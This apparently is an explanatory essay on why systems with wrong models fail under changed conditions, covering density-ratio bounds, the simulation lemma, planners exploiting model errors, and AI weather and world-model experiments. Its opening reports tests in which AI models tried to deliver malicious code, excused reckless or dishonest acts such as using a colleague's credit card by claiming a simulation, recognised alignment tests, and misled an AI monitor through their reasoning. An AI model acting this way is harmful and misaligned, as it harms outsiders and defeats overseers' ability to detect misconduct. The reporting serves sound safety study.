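| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider (% of runs) | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
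| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

Models' beliefs about their situation could distort these figures in both directions. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might attack less often on the real internet. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models' low attack rates may mean that they are better aligned, or only that they recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is the least reassuring, because practical obstacles were its main reason for stopping.

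### Why a model might learn to excuse itself

Developers train models largely in simulated environments, so a model that believes it is in a simulation during training is usually right. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox.

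A model with this history has good reason to expect simulations, and in new surroundings that expectation can be an honest mistake. The history doesn't explain why the model thinks harmful actions are acceptable whenever it suspects a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training favours models that reach conclusions partly because those conclusions allow the task to go ahead. Their evidence is indirect, and Anthropic's data don't clearly support the idea. If training consistently rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on, but the milder forms that Anthropic measured stayed level or declined.

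Different training can reduce the bias. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and trained it on a wider range of alignment exercises, including impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. The copy's average bias score, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had tried a few early exercises of this kind in another version of the model, but released the version without them, partly because its staff found that version more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

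A model's justifications for its actions can also mislead the systems that supervise it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1 per cent when it was included, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

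## Which changes of conditions break which kind of wrong model

In 2026, Claude models attacked real companies during exercises in which the same actions would normally have harmed nobody. An accidental internet connection made their mistakes dangerous. A single change like this may be enough to make any system with a wrong model fail, even if it has done well in tests.

### A rare case in a good record

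Suppose the ferry breaks down on one working day in 2,000, and the delivery robot with the false map makes no deliveries on those days. The robot succeeds on 99.95 per cent of days. If the ferry company stops running the ferry on one day in five, the robot's success rate falls to 80 per cent, although the robot hasn't changed. The trial might not have revealed the problem, because there is a 37 per cent chance of no breakdown in 2,000 days.

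A general bound describes how bad such a fall can be. Let p(x) be the share of case x in testing, q(x) its share in use, and e(x) the system's error rate on that case. Then

new error = Σₓ q(x) · e(x) = Σₓ [q(x) / p(x)] · p(x) · e(x) ≤ maxₓ [q(x) / p(x)] · old error.

The density ratio, q(x)/p(x), measures how many times as common a case x becomes when conditions change. The largest ratio here is 400, for days without a ferry, so the robot's failure rate can rise from 0.05 per cent to at most 400 × 0.05 = 20 per cent. It reaches that bound because all its failures fall on those days. If it failed equally often on every kind of day, the new proportions would not change its failure rate. The overall score before the change is the same in both cases, so testers have to break it down by kind of day.

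They can also estimate the new score in advance by multiplying each test result by its density ratio. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) warns that such methods fail when the two sets of conditions differ too much. Even when these methods work in principle, they may have little data. In a trial of 10,000 days, about five breakdowns would have to represent a fifth of the robot's future.

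The bound assumes covariate shift, which *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) defines as a change in how common the inputs are while the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. The bound also needs a largest ratio between an input's new and old frequency, which may not exist. If river heights follow a bell curve and the average rises by half a standard deviation, a flood four standard deviations above the old average becomes about 6.5 times as common, and one eight above becomes about 48 times as common. The ratio keeps growing for higher floods.

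For a situation that never occurred in testing, p(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the bound permits any error rate. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) finds the same limit in estimating treatment effects. Where two groups don't overlap, the difference in error between them can be arbitrarily large unless researchers make further assumptions. Any confidence about unseen cases must come from something other than the score, such as knowledge of how the system or the world works.

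### Small errors in a long plan

A planner faces an additional problem, because it feeds each prediction back into its model to get the next one. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, limits the resulting error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's predicted reward is never wrong by more than ε_R, and its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε_T in total. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma for a policy's value V and the model's estimate V̂ as

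|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It appears squared in the second term, so a horizon ten times as long can multiply the effect of a transition error by about 100.

The original lemma exaggerates the damage over long horizons, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again at every step. Lobel and Parr track how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which leads to a bound that no one can improve:

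|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The next table applies both bounds to a model that predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next state. The errors are percentages of the highest possible value.

| Effective horizon | Original lemma | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9 | 8 |
| 100 steps | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 steps | 999 | 91 |

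A robot that wrongly expected a 1 per cent chance of permanent breakdown at every step would make an error of exactly this size. With a horizon of 100 steps, it would value endless successful work at half its true worth. Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that picks the best policy under its model loses at most twice the bound.

These guarantees need the one-step error to be small wherever the agent might go, but developers can measure it only where they have data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, with an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Some researchers therefore limit model rollouts to fewer than ten steps. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that error accumulation is blamed too much, and that long plans often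 fail because the one-step error was never small in the states the policy visits.

### Four kinds of change

Whether a wrong model survives a change depends on what changes.

| Change | Example for the delivery robot | Wrong models that survive | Wrong models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases in new proportions | More parcels at night | Any that act correctly in every familiar case, for whatever reason | Those that fail in a case that used to be rare |
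| Altered causes | The ferry stops for good | Those whose errors concern things the change doesn't affect | Heuristics whose cue no longer goes with the right answer, and false beliefs about what is now the best option |
| New goals | The robot has to inspect the bridge | Those whose errors don't matter for the new goal either | Models that are accurate only about the old rewards, and false beliefs that the old preferences cancelled out |
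| Stronger optimisation | The planner compares every route at every hour | Those that never overrate a plan | Those that overrate a plan the search can now find |

A change in causal relationships breaks the density-ratio bound even for familiar inputs, because the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, if surgeons start to use chest drains for something else, a drain on an X-ray stops being a sign of a collapsed lung, even though it looks the same. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a system needs a roughly correct causal model to perform well under all local changes of this kind.

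A system can fail when its goal changes, even if its environment stays the same. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) demonstrates this in a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task, such as the position of the key, and six describe colours and moving distractions. The researchers added random errors to the model's predictions and chose which numbers they affected. Two models had the same total error to within 1 per cent, but the agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one and 37 per cent with the other.

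The researchers built the planner to ignore the six irrelevant numbers, so errors there could do no harm. Even so, the size of the gap shows how poorly total error predicts success. They then changed the task so that one of the colours determined which of two goals was correct, and the other became a deadly trap. At the same total error, the ranking of the models reversed. A developer who chose the model that did best on the first task would have chosen the wrong one for the second.

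Cautious errors hold up better under stronger optimisation than optimistic ones. If a model never overrates a plan, the plan the agent chooses will turn out at least as well as predicted, however many plans it compared. The robot whose model wrongly marks the bridge as unsafe won't cross it, however long it searches. A robot whose model marks a rotten bridge as sound is safe only while the ferry looks better. If its planner starts to consider deliveries at four in the morning, when ferries are rare, it may find one for which the bridge looks quicker.

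### Storms that a weather model had never seen

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately kept strong tropical cyclones out of the training data for FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts global weather six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. They removed every snapshot containing a cyclone of about Category 3 or above from weather records for 1979 to 2015 and trained the network on the rest. They then tested it on 20 storms of about Category 5, the highest category, from 2018 to 2023.

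Removing the strong cyclones cut the training data by a quarter, so a control version was trained on a dataset that lost the same number of snapshots at random but kept all the strong cyclones. The control forecast strong storms about as well as a version trained on everything, so the smaller dataset was not the problem.

The network trained without strong cyclones failed to predict how strong Hurricane Lee would become in 2023. Storms are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower, and Sun and colleagues counted anything below 970 hectopascals as Category 5. Almost all the forecasts from the full version and the control reached that level. Every forecast from the network trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none went below 980 hectopascals in five days. Nothing in the output suggested that the forecast was unreliable. When the researchers started this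 network from storms that were already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that they would weaken, apparently towards the strengths it was trained on.

The network looked fine by the usual measures. It matched the other versions on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest storms. Those paths depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

Some knowledge did transfer between oceans. Networks trained without strong cyclones from either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic did much better on storms in the missing region than the network trained without strong tropical cyclones from anywhere. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms tested, the network trained without that region's strong cyclones did about as well as the fully trained version. The training data for the network without any strong tropical cyclones still included plenty of storms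 outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water. For this network, learning transferred more easily between oceans than between storms with different mechanisms, even when their pressures were similar.

Even the fully trained network seems to have forecast strong cyclones without learning their physics. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward force from pressure nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Both networks' forecasts broke this balance about equally badly within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The fully trained network made better forecasts because it had seen similar storms.

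The experiment used one fairly old model, and newer ones have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares several with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI model FGN predicted storm positions better than that system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. It still underestimated peak winds, whereas the physics-based system stayed within 10 per cent of the reference values. All these AI models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't show that they could forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

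### New colours, new shapes and distant goals

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three learned world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They changed one feature of the scene at a time. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
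| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Size of the agent | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Shape of the agent | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

A new shape can change how the block moves when pushed, so some failures were to be expected. Repainting the background does not affect how the block moves, yet it cut the first two models' success rates by almost nine-tenths. These models had apparently not separated the scene's appearance from its physics. DINO-WM's success rate fell less, but it was lower to begin with.

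Maes and colleagues also tested whether prediction error could identify the plans that would fail. They tested planning on four sets of movements, each less familiar than the last: expert movements from the training data, new expert movements, random movements, and random movements in scenes with every feature varied. Prediction errors rose from each set to the next, but within each set the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A system that stopped plans when prediction error was high would therefore miss many failures or stop many plans that would have worked.

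One reason is that a model's average prediction error includes parts that don't affect which plan it chooses. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the error shared by all the plans being compared from the error in how the plans differ. If a model puts every outcome ten centimetres too far left, it may still rank the plans correctly. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the error in how the plans differ improved the ranking more than correcting only the shared error.

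The length of the task also matters. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of LeWM on a two-room task. As the one-step error fell from 0.829 to 0.410 to 0.116, success on goals 25 steps away rose from 78 to 84 to 94 per cent. For more distant goals, with a limit of 50 steps, the same versions succeeded 54, 12 and 20 per cent of the time, so the version with the largest one-step error did best.

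*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) concludes that the model needed no improvement, even in its long-range predictions, and that the fault was in the planner's objective, the rule it used to score how close a predicted state was to the goal. Retraining the model would therefore have been the wrong remedy. This is another case of a model that holds information its planner can't use.

### Planners that find their model's mistakes

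A planner keeps the plan that its model rates highest. A plan can be rated highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds. Suppose all the plans are in fact equally good and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The top-rated plan among 10 will be overrated by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top-rated plan among 1,000 by 3.2. Researchers call this tendency to select plans that the model overrates "model exploitation".

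In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. In the least random version of the imitation, the monsters didn't fire whatever the agent did, so it usually got a perfect score of 2,100. In the real game it scored lower than an agent that moved at random, which got about 210 points according to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the work. Making the imitation more random made it harder to exploit, but too much randomness made it impossible for the agent to learn.

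*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem exactly. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that it prefers the worse one. Take any set of policies that includes all the small variations on at least one policy that sometimes tries every action. The theorem is that a model is exploitable on such a set unless it ranks every policy there as reality does, or one of the two rankings is a complete tie. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

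This sounds worse than it is, because the definition counts even tiny mistakes in ranking and the theorem doesn't show that a planner will find them. If one ignores mistakes in which either value gap is at most ε, there is a safe horizon. A simplified version of the result guarantees safety when

1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ),

where δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state. To plan safely ten times as far ahead, an agent needs a model with one-hundredth of the error.

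Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out a planner's best plan after every round of its search to measure how often exploitation happens. On a task called Wall, where an agent must get through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds. It fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, while the results predicted by the model kept improving. The plan from round 30 failed on 52 per cent of the problems that the planner had solved at some earlier or final round.

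The effect was not universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. MuZero's policy prior also reduces the danger by keeping the search near moves that its model predicts well. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on one control task, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. On Wall, a planner succeeded 88 per cent of the time when it stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan. A second plan does not help if the first has already led to an irreversible failure, such as a robot falling through a rotten bridge.

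Such failures can also come from the planner's search. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner, with the same model, scoring rule and budget, would have avoided it. A success rate alone doesn't separate these failures from those the model makes unavoidable.

### What would justify trust

The simplest protection is to use a system only in conditions where someone has tested it. Operators could let the robot out only on days when the ferry is running. Forecasters could use an AI model for a cyclone's path and a physics-based one for its peak winds. The permitted conditions have to cover the system's goals and the amount of search as well as its inputs, since good results after ten rounds of planning on Wall would have been weak evidence of how the system would perform at round 30.

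Software that detects unfamiliar inputs could enforce such limits and would probably flag a repainted background. It is much less useful against exploitation, because the planner has already selected a plan whose predicted result looks normal. Tian and colleagues tried to separate plans that would fail from those that would work, using several scores based on the model's predictions. The AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.63, so none of the scores was much better than guessing. On a second task, keeping actions within the range of the training data did not change the failure rate, because the model could also mispredict the result of familiar actions in a new combination.

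A check for inconsistency worked better. A small extra network infers what movement would have produced the states that the model predicts. If this differs from the movement in the plan, the planner gives the plan a lower score. The check raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 per cent but brought no significant gain where exploitation had been rare.

There is more reason for trust when someone has found the likely cause of a system's failures and confirmed it by changing it. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data, where the agent moved two units in the pictures for every one unit in the recorded positions. The model had learned both, and its error on validation data looked normal, but it underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent. After further training on corrected positions, the planner lost 5 per cent of the problems it had solved, instead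 of 52 per cent. The same training on the uncorrected positions hardly helped, so the improvement came from the correction.

Testers can also stage rare cases instead of waiting for them. If a system passes all 300 independent tests of a rare case, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate there is below about 1 per cent. If the case makes up one in 2,000 ordinary test items, they would need about 600,000 items to get 300 tests of it by chance. *SAFER* (2026) applies a similar idea to training self-driving cars. It stages failures that a planner might run into, has an expert annotate them, and then keeps refitting the model on the states that the planner actually reaches.

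Staging works only for cases that somebody has thought of and can reproduce. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) search for small changes to the weather that would turn an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one. They turned Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that followed a path like Sandy's to the American coast, with a pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. But such a search can exploit errors in its weather model, as a planner can, so the storms need checking against physics. A language model may also recognise a staged case as a test and behave differently.

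### Medicines, and agents that change their own conditions

None of these safeguards requires a full understanding of the system, and people often rely on things they don't fully understand. Doctors recommended aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to trust it, because new patients resembled those in whom it had already worked and human bodies change slowly, so the density ratios in the bound were small. Explanations can also be wrong, as Sommerfeld's was, and a large and varied test record remains evidence even when they are. The fully trained FourCastNet is useful for forecasting storms even though it gets the balance of forces inside them wrong.

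The aspirin analogy is good for a system that answers the same kinds of question for the same kinds of user. It is weaker for a capable agent, which partly chooses the situations it meets. The shares q(x) depend on the agent's policy, so they change when it gets better at planning, even if nothing else does. Nothing steers aspirin towards patients for whom its trials were misleading, but a planner's search can lead the agent to exactly the states where its model is too optimistic.

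Antibiotics are the more worrying comparison because, even after they pass careful trials, their widespread use favours resistant bacteria, and the trial evidence gradually goes out of date. People can also adapt to an AI system, for example by learning to step in front of a robot that always stops. A system that learns from its own experience may preserve its errors too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mistake can pass from a prediction to an action, and then to the observations the system learns from next.

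Continued monitoring and retesting can deal with much of this, as they do for medicines, provided the changes are slow and the first failures are not disastrous. The delivery robot would need such monitoring even if the ferry never stopped running. Suppose the company buys 500 more robots with the same map because the first one made perfect deliveries for a year. They all queue for the ferry, so the crossing now takes two hours and the empty bridge has become the faster route, which a trial with one robot could not have revealed.
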